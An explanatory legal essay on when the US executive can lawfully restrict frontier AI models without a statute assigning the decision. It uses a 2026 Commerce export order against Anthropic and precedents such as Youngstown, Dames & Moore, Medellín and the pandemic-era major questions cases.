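# Executive action on AI where no statute assigns the decision

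## What it means for a statute to leave an AI decision unassigned

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, as The Next Web (2026) reported, so it switched both models off for every customer until Commerce lifted the order on June 30. Congress had passed no law on who may take an AI model out of use, and Commerce acted under an export statute.

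Governments face a growing number of decisions about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These include who may use a model, whether its developer may release it, and who may rent the computing power to train the next one. Such a decision is unassigned if no statute gives it to any official, or if a statute covers it only when someone stretches the words. The executive (the president or ministers, and the departments under them) may still be able to act lawfully, though much depends on where the official's power comes from. Courts have already dealt with this problem outside AI, in disputes over steel mills, encryption software and pandemic rules.

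### Where an executive's power comes from

An executive can draw power from a constitution, from a statute, or from owning something others want. In the United States, Article II of the Constitution makes the President commander in chief and head of the executive branch, and gives the President a large share of the power over foreign relations.

Most everyday executive power comes from statutes in which Congress delegates a decision to an official, usually with some limits. The delegation behind the June order is in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). In the section codified as *Administration of export controls*, Congress told the President to rely on the Secretary of Commerce, the Secretary of Defense and several other officials, by delegation where appropriate. In practice, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of Commerce, runs the system for civilian goods and technology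 through its Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

When the government acts as an owner, it can choose its suppliers and bargain over terms, much as any large customer can, even if it has no power to regulate them. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, including Anthropic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). But Congress provides the money and sets many of the rules on how agencies may spend it, so a President who adds new terms may still face the question of what Congress has authorized.

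Presidents usually set policy through executive orders, which are written instructions to the executive branch. Richards (2021) notes in *Executive Orders* that the Constitution does not mention these orders and no statute grants a general power to issue them. Lawyers accept the power as inherent in the office, but an order has legal effect only if it has a basis in Article II or in a delegation from Congress. Congress can also ratify an order afterwards by passing a statute and, Richards adds, in rare circumstances by doing nothing. An order can tell agencies how to behave, but it binds a private company only if the Constitution or a statute supports doing so. The document's title matters little, since Richards finds no general rule that a President must use one type of directive for one type of task.

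"Acquiescence" is lawyers' term for a legislature's long silence about a practice it knows about, and it already matters for AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that Congress appears to have ratified that reading by acquiescence. It is a separate question whether the reading also covers a person who only uses a model over a network.

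### Four kinds of gap

A decision about AI can go unassigned in four ways.

1. No statute exists. No federal law requires a developer to get permission before it releases a frontier model to the American public.
2. Congress wrote the statute for another purpose. Commerce used export law to stop people from typing questions into Fable 5.
3. The statute has expired. A House draft described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) would require safety audits of large AI developers for three years, after which the duty would lapse unless Congress renewed it.
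4. The statute names a power but leaves out the official, the standard or the procedure. ECRA allows interim controls on emerging technology and contains no measure of how capable an AI model must be before they apply.

People can disagree about whether a gap exists. In its June letter, Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied the restriction to foreign nationals from every country. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that the rule is a poor fit, mainly because a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and someone who sends a prompt to Fable 5 never sees the source code or the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. If the authority holds, Congress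 assigned this decision in 2018 without foreseeing the product, but if the essay is right, Commerce made a decision that Congress had not assigned to it.

An entire system of controls may depend on when a statute expires. Congress wrote an end date into the Export Administration Act of 1979, according to a termination note in the U.S. Code. When the act lapsed, presidents kept its rules in force by declaring emergencies.

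A missing standard or procedure is easier to overlook, because the official can point to a real power. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the June order had gone through no interagency review and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026). He also described the order as a step toward objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*), so the restriction was imposed before those standards existed. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already written to Commerce on June 18 to ask what legal authority, technical evaluations, review process and criteria it had used (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*).

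### Five routes around a gap

When no statute assigns an AI decision, an executive branch that wants to act can claim inherent power, rely on a statute written for another purpose, declare an emergency, attach conditions to the money it spends, or ask for voluntary cooperation. These approaches can overlap, and a government may use several against the same company.

A claim of inherent power rests on the Constitution alone. It is easiest to sustain inside the government, where the President is managing subordinates, but it has limits even there. In February 2026, President Trump directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and a federal judge temporarily blocked the directive the next month. The claim is much harder to sustain against private parties, and courts test it by asking what Congress has said on the subject, as they have since the steel seizure case of 1952.

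Borrowing a statute gives the executive something firmer to cite. The June order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice from BIS telling one company that it now needs a license for a stated transaction. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly about semiconductor exports to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, which describes the tool as familiar but the breadth of this use as unprecedented. The letters can work quickly, and the law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. They also leave outsiders guessing about the reasons, and Just Security suggests that Commerce may have no alternative to one-off private directives unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules for AI. The legal risk for the executive is that the borrowed statute will not cover the decision, especially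 under the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authorization from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political importance.

The President can activate some statutory powers himself by declaring a national emergency, but the statute must still cover the action he takes. The main example is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets the President regulate certain foreign transactions after such a declaration. In one respect IEEPA seems better suited to AI access than export law, because the Treasury's sanctions on Russia under IEEPA already cover some cloud-based services. The Harvard Law Review essay still considers it a weaker basis for the June order. Congress has barred the use of IEEPA against "informational materials", which might well describe a chatbot's answers. An existing emergency order on communications technology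 would not have helped much either, since it concerned imports from foreign adversaries, while the June order concerned foreigners' access to an American product.

Conditions on federal money affect only those who want the money, though that may be nearly everyone. In December 2025, an executive order directed the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband program from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. The President had no statute that cancelled those laws, so he used the funding to discourage states from keeping them. Broadband Breakfast reports that attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected. A state can argue that Congress set the terms of the program and the President cannot add to them.

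A request to a company requires less legal authority than any other form of executive action. Executive Order 14409, of June 2, 2026, set up a framework in which developers may show the government a model before release, for a review of up to 30 days, and it expressly creates no licensing requirement. The administration also reportedly asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. HSF Kramer doubts that the word "voluntary" fits. Anthropic had given officials a preview of its model and worked with them on the risks, and the export order came ten days after the framework. A developer that receives a request now knows what may happen if it refuses. If a company agrees to a request, a court has very little to set aside unless someone can prove that the company agreed because of a threat.

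### How a dispute reaches a court

American courts review a doubtful executive act only if someone with standing sues. Standing requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court order could repair. The company that receives the order plainly has standing, but it may have good reasons not to sue. Anthropic chose to work with Commerce on the June order, and HSF Kramer recommends that firms in the same position consider whether negotiation would bring a faster and better result than a lawsuit.

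The suit came from an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada. Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and called the model integral to building and running its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Its injury was indirect, because Commerce had ordered Anthropic to act and Anthropic had cut Legion off. Having staff in Canada helped Legion on this point, since the order covered foreign nationals directly. Legion's American users lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from everyone else, and the government could have argued that Anthropic caused that part of the loss.

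A plaintiff with standing then needs a legal claim. Claims against an agency ordinarily arise under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), which requires agencies to publish many rules in draft and take comments, and lets courts set aside agency action that is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's statute. The APA does not cover the President, because the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the President is not an "agency". *Reviewing Presidential Orders*, a law review article, describes how direct suits against presidential orders therefore fall well outside the framework that lawyers have built around the act. Plaintiffs often sue the officials who carry out the order instead.

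Congress also exempted export control functions under ECRA, with narrow exceptions, from the APA's rulemaking provisions and its whole chapter on judicial review (50 U.S.C. § 4821). This is probably the most important procedural fact about the June order. The 1979 act had a similar exemption. A paper in an appendix to a National Academies study argued at the time that more review would not endanger national security or foreign policy if courts kept to nonpolitical questions, but Congress kept the exemption. For other statutes, agencies can try to invoke an APA exception for foreign affairs functions. The State Department claimed a broad one in March 2025, though trade lawyers told Export Compliance Daily, in *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025), that judges would decide its scope.

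A plaintiff can still claim that an official acted ultra vires, beyond the legal power of the office. Courts heard such claims before the APA existed and still hear them where it does not apply, but they are harder to win. In an APA case the judge looks for the best reading of the statute, whereas an ultra vires plaintiff generally has to show that the official plainly exceeded the power, so the official's strained reading may survive. Legion argued that Commerce had gone beyond both ECRA and IEEPA. Yet even the Harvard Law Review essay, which doubts the order at nearly every step, concludes that the order's legal backing is "novel and uncertain", which falls short of plainly unlawful.

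Constitutional claims do not depend on the APA either. Anthropic won on two such claims in a separate dispute, after the Defense Department labelled the company a supply chain risk. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the government's record as slim. In August it vacated the designation for violating the First Amendment's protection of speech, the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, and the APA. A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation based on a different procurement statute, the Congressional Research Service reports. Judges were willing to examine a national security label, and the outcome varied with the statute and the court.

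All of these claims can fail if the government withdraws the order before a court rules, because courts decide live disputes and a withdrawal usually makes the case moot. The June order lasted eighteen days. Legion sued on the eleventh and dropped its claims within about two weeks, after news that the government had rescinded the directive (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). No judge ruled on whether Commerce had the power, so it remains free to send another such letter and defend it with the same argument.

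The government argued mootness more openly in a suit over export rules for 3-D-printed gun files, *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023). In 2021 it told the court that the claims were moot because the State Department no longer regulated the files under those rules. A court can still continue with a case if the government might easily resume what it stopped. According to Law360's *Judge Questions Whether 'Lawfare' Fund Fight Is Really Moot*, a Virginia federal judge worried that the administration's cancelled "Anti-Weaponization Fund" might come back in another form. Legion could have tried the same argument if it had stayed in court.

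### What US federal law assigns, as of December 2026

Congress has assigned a number of AI decisions, most of them not directly about frontier models. AI Law Wiki's *United States Federal Authorities*, a list that runs to May 2026, includes the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent. The Justice Department prosecutes offenders, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces the platforms' duty to remove the images. Most of the other statutes on the list deal with the government's own conduct, such as the inventories agencies must keep of their AI uses and the training of procurement officials.

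General statutes assign some other AI decisions. Procurement law lets the Defense Department exclude suppliers it considers a risk, though the two Anthropic rulings left the limits of that power unsettled. ECRA gives Commerce authority over exports of advanced chips. The law is still changing on rented computing, where a foreign developer uses the chips over a network without taking delivery. Commerce issued an interim rule on November 16 to close a loophole through which Chinese developers rented restricted chips in overseas data centers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In early December, congressional leaders were preparing to add a provision on such remote access to the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but it was not yet law.

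No federal statute specifies who may approve or refuse the release of a frontier model, who may order a running one shut down, or what test that official should apply. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two bills that would assign emergency powers over models to different departments under different conditions. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a shutdown power after certain catastrophic incidents. For now, the government relies on the voluntary review of June and on a voluntary accord that the heads of leading AI companies signed with Trump in September. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord's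 main content as safety checks by internal and external auditors.

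## The steel seizure and the Iran hostage settlement: acting with no statute

If a developer refused the voluntary reviews, a President could order it to hold back a model and claim that the Constitution alone authorized the order. A court would test that claim mainly against *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on President Harry Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills.

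### The steel mills

In late 1951, with American troops fighting in Korea, the steelworkers' union and the steel companies failed to agree on new contracts, and the union gave notice of a strike. Truman sent the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal body that could recommend terms but not impose them. The union postponed the strike while the board worked. The board issued its recommendations in March 1952, and the union accepted them but the companies did not. The union then called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9.

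A few hours before the deadline, Truman signed an executive order directing Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the mills and keep them running. Sawyer kept the companies' presidents on as managers for the government. Truman reported to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, but Congress took no action.

Three statutes gave Truman other tools. Under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, he could have appointed a board of inquiry and then asked a court to delay the strike for up to 80 days, but the government argued that the Wage Stabilization Board had already achieved a better result by delaying it for 99. The Selective Service Act of 1948 let him seize a plant that failed to fill a government order for defense goods. The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), which lets the President direct industry for national defense, had its own procedure for taking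 property, but the government called it "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis.

The government admitted that no statute authorized Truman's seizure. His position was weakened further because Congress had considered granting this power when it drafted the Taft-Hartley Act. The House voted by more than three to one against an amendment that would have let the President seize an industry facing a shutdown. A Senate committee chairman explained that Congress preferred to pass a special law if a particular emergency called for one.

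The companies obeyed under protest and sued Sawyer. The government's lawyers argued that the companies could wait and claim compensation later. The justices replied that the damage from a government takeover of a running business was hard to measure, and that earlier cases made it doubtful whether the companies could recover anything for an unlawful seizure. On June 2, less than eight weeks after the order, the Court ruled against Truman, six to three.

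### Black, Jackson and Frankfurter

Justice Hugo Black wrote in the opinion of the Court that the President's power "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself." No act of Congress authorized the seizure. Black reasoned that the President's command of the armed forces did not extend to taking private property to stop a labor dispute, and that his duty to carry out the laws implied that somebody else made them. He also pointed out that Truman's order looked like a statute, because it gave reasons for a policy, announced the policy, and authorized an official to write further rules. The government cited earlier presidents who had seized businesses without a statute. Black answered that, even if they had, Congress still had its exclusive power to make laws.

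On this view, it hardly matters whether Congress has been silent, because a decision that requires a law belongs to Congress until Congress delegates it.

Justice Robert Jackson joined Black's opinion but also wrote his own, which later courts have used far more than Black's. He thought a President's power changes with what Congress has done, and he sorted the possibilities into a grouping he called "somewhat over-simplified."

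1. The President acts with Congress's express or implied authorization. His power is then at its greatest, because he has his own powers plus everything that Congress can delegate. Anyone who challenges him carries a heavy burden.
2. Congress has neither granted the power nor denied it. The President has only his own powers, but there is a "zone of twilight" in which he and Congress may share authority, or in which nobody is certain who holds it. Inaction by Congress may in practice invite him to act. Jackson expected the outcome of such cases to depend on "the imperatives of events" more than on legal theory.
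3. The President acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. He then has his own powers minus any powers that Congress has over the subject. A court can uphold him only by finding that Congress may not legislate on the matter at all.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category. Congress had passed three sets of rules on when the government could take over private plants or deal with a national strike, and Truman had bypassed all of them. Jackson also distrusted precedents set by presidents. The government relied heavily on Franklin Roosevelt's seizure of an aircraft plant in June 1941, when Jackson was Attorney General. He wrote that a judge could not accept a government lawyer's past statements as authority, "even if the advocate was himself."

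Justice Felix Frankfurter gave practice more weight. He would treat a practice as a "gloss" on the words "executive Power" in Article II if presidents had followed it repeatedly and without a break, and Congress had long known about it and never questioned it. By his count, Congress had authorized seizures by statute at least sixteen times since 1916, always with limits. Woodrow Wilson had claimed a statutory basis for all eleven of his industrial seizures. Roosevelt made twelve before Congress passed a new seizure law in June 1943, but three of those had a statutory basis and six others followed the declaration of war. Frankfurter thought the remaining three, all between June and December 1941, were far too few to establish such a practice. He also read the 1947 vote as a prohibition, just as binding as if Congress had written it into the act.

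The six justices who ruled against Truman therefore disagreed about when a President may act without a statute. Fisher, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, notes that only Black and Justice William Douglas insisted on specific authority for the seizure. Justice Tom Clark would have let the President's power depend on the gravity of the emergency if Congress had not already set procedures for it. Justice Harold Burton expressly declined to decide the case of an imminent invasion, and the three dissenters would have upheld the seizure. Counting Jackson's twilight zone and the questions Frankfurter left open, seven of the nine justices left a President at least some room to act without a statute.

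### How much practice is enough

Frankfurter took his standard from *United States v. Midwest Oil Company* (1915), a case about public land. In 1897 Congress had allowed citizens to explore public land containing oil and buy it at a nominal price. By 1909 they were claiming it so fast that officials expected the government would have to buy back oil it had practically given away, to supply the Navy. President William Howard Taft withdrew the public lands within an area of about three million acres in California and Wyoming, pending new legislation. Prospectors drilled on some of the withdrawn land anyway and passed their claim to the Midwest Oil Company. The government sued for the land and for 50,000 barrels of oil.

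Justice Joseph Lamar, writing for the majority, found it enough that presidents had been setting land aside without a statute for 80 years. He declined to decide whether the President would have had this power if the question were new. Lamar counted at least 252 such orders: 99 for Indian reservations, 109 for military purposes and 44 for bird reserves. Congress had also known about withdrawals like Taft's. In 1902 the Senate asked which lands officials had withdrawn and on what authority. The Land Office sent back a list of about a hundred withdrawals and claimed that long practice and the needs of administration justified them. Congress did not object, and Lamar concluded that its silence was acquiescence.

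Lamar added two limits. A President cannot create a power by using it often, since the practice only raises a presumption that Congress has agreed. The argument also depended on the government owning the land, which let Lamar compare the President to an agent looking after an owner's property. A withdrawal took nothing from a citizen who had not yet acquired a right under the land laws. Truman could not make these points about the steel mills because they were privately owned.

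Three justices dissented. Justice William Day objected that the Constitution gives Congress the power to dispose of public land, and he found nothing in it to suggest that the President could gain part of that power through Congress's inaction. He read the Court's earlier cases as upholding withdrawals only for purposes Congress had already approved, or where Congress's own land grants conflicted.

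### The hostage settlement

The acquiescence argument had its largest success in foreign affairs. In November 1979 Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. Ten days later President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency under IEEPA and froze Iranian government property, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). Iran already owed many American companies money, and some asked courts to hold the frozen assets until they could collect. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm, claimed more than $3 million and obtained court orders called attachments against the property of Iranian banks, according to PastPaperHero's *Dames & Moore v. Regan*.

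In January 1981 the United States and Iran agreed on terms for the hostages' release. To carry them out, the President cancelled the attachments, ordered the transfer of the assets to Iran, and suspended the companies' lawsuits so that their claims could go to an international tribunal. The firm challenged all three actions.

IEEPA covered the first two actions. It let the President nullify interests in foreign property and order the property transferred during an emergency, so the Court placed these actions in Jackson's first category. The companies had also been warned. *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (Gillman, Graber and Whittington 2013) explains that Treasury rules issued with the freeze had made any claim on the assets void unless the government authorized it. Dames & Moore held its attachments under a license the government could revoke.

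The suspension of lawsuits was harder to justify. A company's claim for payment is separate from the Iranian property it hopes to collect from, and neither IEEPA nor the Hostage Act, a nineteenth-century law on Americans imprisoned abroad, directly authorized the President to suspend such claims. The justices upheld the suspension anyway. According to the Constitutional Law Reporter, they found that Congress had "implicitly approved" of presidents settling such claims by executive agreement. The English headnotes to *Dames & Moore v. Regan* from Taiwan's Judicial Yuan say the Court inferred this approval from the kind of laws Congress had passed on international crises and from its history of acquiescing in earlier settlements.

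This reasoning is hard to square with the steel case. In both cases, Congress had passed laws close to the subject that stopped short of the action the President took. In 1952 the justices treated those laws as a sign that Congress had withheld the power, but in 1981 they treated them as a sign that Congress wanted the President to have wide discretion. Differences between the cases may justify this. Congress had never voted down a power to settle foreign claims, and presidents had been settling them for well over a century. The companies also got another place to bring their claims, while the steel owners had received nothing comparable. But the Court was also under pressure. It heard the case on June 24 and decided it on July 2, ahead of a July 19 deadline for handing over assets. Iran had already released the hostages, so a ruling against the President could not have restored his earlier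 bargaining position.

Lawyers also describe the basis of the ruling in different ways. An encyclopedia entry, *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, attributes the ruling to the President's constitutional powers over foreign affairs, with Congress's acquiescence as support. If that is right, the ruling offers little help to a President acting domestically, because he has no such power there for Congress's acquiescence to support.

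### The limit set in 2008

*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) narrowed the argument that a president may act because Congress has acquiesced. Texas had sentenced José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican national, to death for murder without telling him, as a treaty required, that he could have his consulate notified of his arrest. The International Court of Justice ruled that American courts should review his case and others like it. Texas refused because he had raised the point too late under state law. In 2005 President George W. Bush issued a memorandum requiring state courts to comply with the international ruling, and government lawyers argued that Congress had acquiesced in presidents' handling of earlier rulings.

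The Court rejected the argument. The Congressional Research Service notes that Justice John Paul Stevens agreed only with the result and three justices dissented. The majority called Jackson's categories the "accepted framework" and held that congressional acquiescence matters only in the second category. Bush's memorandum fell into the third category to the extent that it relied on the treaties, because the Senate had approved them on the understanding that they would not operate as domestic law until Congress passed a statute.

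The majority then looked at the past actions that Congress had supposedly accepted. In one dispute, the United States had declined to pay Nicaragua the reparations that the international court said it owed. In two others, about foreigners on death row, the State Department had written to state officials to encourage clemency or ask for a delay. No President had ordered a state court to set aside its own rules, so Congress had never had the chance to accept such a power. The hostage case did not help Bush either, because the justices confined it to agreements that settle civil claims between Americans and foreign governments or nationals, a practice more than 200 years old.

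### What silence can mean

A court that relies on acquiescence has to decide why Congress did nothing. The 1902 exchange over public land is about as strong as evidence of consent gets, because the Senate asked the relevant question and received an answer. Congress also built on some of the orders by turning one withdrawn area into a national park and making it a crime to disturb birds on reserves that presidents had created.

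Congress's silence is often just as likely to reflect inattention as approval. In the land case, the government conceded that no publication reliably showed which of the older orders were authorized by statute, as Day noted in a footnote to his dissent. If the government's lawyers could not tell, members of Congress presumably could not either. Even a majority that notices and objects may stay silent, because the President can veto its bill and an override requires two-thirds of both houses. A later section discusses Congress's silence during the years when the export statute had lapsed.

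A bill to grant the President a power can fail without Congress meaning to deny him that power. In 1910 Congress was considering a bill to give the President express power over land withdrawals. Most members of the Senate committee thought he already had a broader power, and they supported the bill because it would restrict him. If the bill had failed, a court might have taken the vote as proof that Congress meant to deny him a power that many senators believed he had.

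A more basic objection applies to reading anything into what Congress does not pass. The majority in *Medellín* stressed that a federal law requires passage by both houses and either the President's signature or a veto override. Neither silence nor a defeated amendment meets these requirements, so the objection applies to Frankfurter's use of the 1947 vote as much as to a President's claim of consent. Frankfurter had a partial answer, because Congress did pass the Taft-Hartley Act in 1947, and he was using the defeated amendment to interpret a statute that dealt with the same emergency.

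Lamar defended acquiescence on practical grounds. Officials, legislators and citizens arrange their affairs around a settled practice, and a court that overturned it after 80 years would disrupt those arrangements. This is a good reason to leave old practices alone, but it gives almost no support to a new one. One finding of acquiescence can also become the basis for another. *History of Public Land Law Development* describes how an Attorney General's opinion relied on Congress's acquiescence to interpret the statute that came out of the 1910 debate. Congress's silence about that opinion after 1941 then became a further reason to think it was right.

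### An order not to release a model

Suppose a developer plans to offer a new model to the American public and the President orders it not to. He declares the model dangerous but cites no statute, so he cannot rely on Jackson's first category. A free-speech challenge would be a separate matter.

If Congress has been silent, the order falls into the second category, and the President's first difficulty is the lack of an established practice. The government has reviewed frontier models before release for only a short time, and it has done so by request. Even if Congress tolerated those reviews for decades, the reasoning in *Medellín* would count against him. The letters to state officials in that case were also requests, and the Court refused to treat persuasion as a precedent for compulsion. The June order against Anthropic does not establish a practice either, since Commerce claimed statutory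 authority for it and withdrew it after eighteen days. Lamar's comparison with an agent managing an owner's land also does not apply, because the model is the developer's property.

The developer could also argue that Congress has not been silent. In the steel case, Clark relied on a ruling from the early 1800s about a ship called the *Flying Fish*. Congress had authorized the seizure of ships sailing to French ports, the President's instructions also covered ships sailing from them, and the Court held the wider instructions unlawful. The developer might say that ECRA, by giving the government control over exports, similarly excludes control over releases at home. This argument seems weak, because the law on French trade dealt with the same ships and voyages, while Congress wrote ECRA about foreign trade and may never have thought about domestic releases.

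The remaining argument for an order blocking an AI release is the emergency itself. Black would strike the order down as lawmaking by the President. Clark would ask how grave the danger was, and Jackson allowed that events might decide the question. Frankfurter left open a seizure for a short and explicitly temporary period that would end automatically unless Congress approved it, and a President's lawyers might copy that design. An order that stopped a release for two weeks because of a specific and imminent danger would have a real chance with judges who think as Clark, Jackson and Frankfurter did, and a much better chance than a ban with no end date.

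Suppose Congress has voted down a bill to license frontier models. The President's lawyers would say the vote changed nothing, because Congress rejected a permanent licensing system and he has ordered one emergency halt. That argument has some force if the bill failed on its own. It would be much weaker if Congress had passed a law on frontier models, perhaps one requiring audits, after removing a clause that let the President stop a release. That would closely resemble what Congress did in 1947, and the order would probably fall into the third category. The President would then have to show that Congress has no power to regulate the release of a commercial product, which no court is likely to accept.

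A President who expects to lose a vote therefore has a reason not to ask for one. Truman's administration asked Congress for several new powers after the Korean War began, but Frankfurter noted that it never asked for seizure power.

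## Evictions, vaccines and tariffs: old statutes stretched to new problems

An official who would rather not ask Congress for a new power can look for it in an old statute. Congress often uses broad terms, telling an agency to do what is "necessary" or to "regulate" some activity, and these may seem to cover a problem that nobody foresaw when the law passed. Between 2021 and 2026 the Supreme Court decided several disputes over how much power such terms grant. Most arose from the pandemic and the largest concerned tariffs, but the same reasoning applies to an agency that claims authority over AI models under a law about exports or industrial supply.

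### The eviction ban

In March 2020 Congress banned evictions for 120 days from homes with federal assistance or federally backed loans. It let the ban expire in July. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) then imposed its own ban, which covered all residential property in the country and carried criminal penalties.

The CDC relied on section 361(a) of the 1944 Public Health Service Act, which allows regulations that the official in charge judges "necessary to prevent" diseases from entering the country or spreading between states. The section then lists methods such as fumigation, pest extermination and the destruction of infected animals, ending with "other measures".

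The majority in the Supreme Court's *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021) thought the statute's list showed what kind of measure Congress had in mind. Fumigation acts on the disease itself, while an eviction ban helps only indirectly, by keeping tenants in their homes when, if evicted, some would move to another state and some of those would carry the virus.

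Even if the words had been ambiguous, the majority said, the scale of the ban would have counted against the CDC. The ban covered at least 80 percent of the country, including between 6 and 17 million tenants at risk of eviction. Congress had provided nearly $50 billion in rental aid, which the majority used as a rough measure of the ban's economic impact. Landlord-tenant law also belongs mainly to the states. Officials had rarely used the section since 1944, and then mostly to quarantine people or to ban the sale of disease-carrying animals, such as small turtles with salmonella. The government could name no limit on the power except the CDC's own judgment of what was necessary, and the majority asked whether the CDC could also order free grocery deliveries for the sick or free high-speed internet for people working from home.

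The vote was six to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services*. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, read the list of methods as an addition to the CDC's powers. One of the section's drafters had told Congress in 1944 that the list was meant to authorize inspections and other steps needed to enforce a quarantine. Breyer also cited a health department that in 1920 had forbidden landlords to remove influenza patients. Everyone agreed that the CDC could impose quarantines, which arguably restrict people more than a limit on evictions restricts landlords.

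The two sides also disagreed about what Congress's actions implied. In December 2020 Congress extended the CDC's ban for one month and named section 361 in the extension. Breyer took this as a sign that Congress accepted the CDC's reading. The majority pointed out that by the summer of 2021 Congress knew a further extension would almost surely need a new law, and it passed none. A one-month extension during a pandemic seems weak evidence that Congress consented to a permanent power, though it is stronger evidence than the silence that presidents have relied on in other cases.

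The eviction ban had lasted most of a year by the time the Supreme Court ended it. The Court had left it in place in June 2021, when Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who thought it unlawful, cast the deciding vote to keep it because it was due to expire in a few weeks. It expired on July 31, and three days later the CDC imposed a slightly narrower version. An agency with a weak legal argument can therefore get much of what it wants before a court stops it.

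### Two vaccine rules, one day

On January 13, 2022, the Supreme Court reached opposite results on two vaccine requirements. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department's workplace safety agency, had told employers with at least 100 workers to require either vaccination or weekly tests and masks. Its statute allows emergency standards and refers to "safe and healthful working conditions." In the 2026 tariff decision, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Court in *NFIB v. OSHA* had declined to read those words as authority to impose a vaccine mandate on 84 million Americans.

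The Court ruled against OSHA, six to three. The majority distinguished between dangers that come from a job and dangers that people also face at home, at school and at sports events. In the majority's view, OSHA could regulate the risk to researchers who handled the virus, for example, but a rule for nearly every large employer was a general public health measure. OSHA had also never issued a similar rule in its half century.

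In *Biden v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court voted five to four to let a vaccine rule for health workers take effect. The Secretary of Health and Human Services had required vaccination for staff at hospitals and other facilities that take money from Medicare and Medicaid, the main federal health insurance programs. These facilities had about 10 million workers. The statutes let the Secretary set conditions he finds necessary for patients' health and safety, and the majority thought a rule to stop staff from infecting patients easily fit that description. Secretaries had long imposed detailed conditions on these facilities, including programs to control infection.

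Roberts and Kavanaugh were the only justices who voted against OSHA and for the health-worker rule. Both rules were new and both covered millions of people, so neither novelty nor size can explain the difference. The majority in the health-worker case admitted that the Secretary had never gone this far before, and answered that he had never faced an infection problem on this scale. What seems to have decided the matter was how closely each rule matched the job Congress had given the official. It also helped that the health facilities had accepted federal money on conditions. (A third mandate, for employees of federal contractors, relied on the government's power as a buyer and belongs with the later discussion of contracts.)

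### Clear authorization, and the end of deference

Five months later, in *West Virginia v. EPA*, the justices named the major questions doctrine in a majority opinion for the first time and gave it its standard form. The Environmental Protection Agency could set limits for power plants based on the "best system of emission reduction", and it had read this phrase as authority to move the country's electricity generation away from coal. The justices ruled against the agency, six to three. They held that an agency claiming a power of vast economic or political significance must show clear authorization from Congress, not just a plausible reading of the text. They reasoned that the Constitution assigns lawmaking to Congress and that, in practice, Congress is unlikely to hand over a very important decision in vague words.

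The major questions doctrine makes a difference only if the agency would otherwise win. Kavanaugh explained in his tariff dissent that a case raises a major question when a general phrase, read ordinarily, covers the action but does not mention it specifically. If the phrase does not cover the action at all, the agency loses regardless of the doctrine.

Judges must then decide what counts as clear, since Congress does not have to use any particular word. Kavanaugh and Justice Neil Gorsuch, who disagreed about the tariffs, used the same four clues: whether the official had suddenly found a large power in an old statute, how earlier officials had read that statute, whether the power matched the official's expertise, and whether the official was relying on a minor or cryptic provision.

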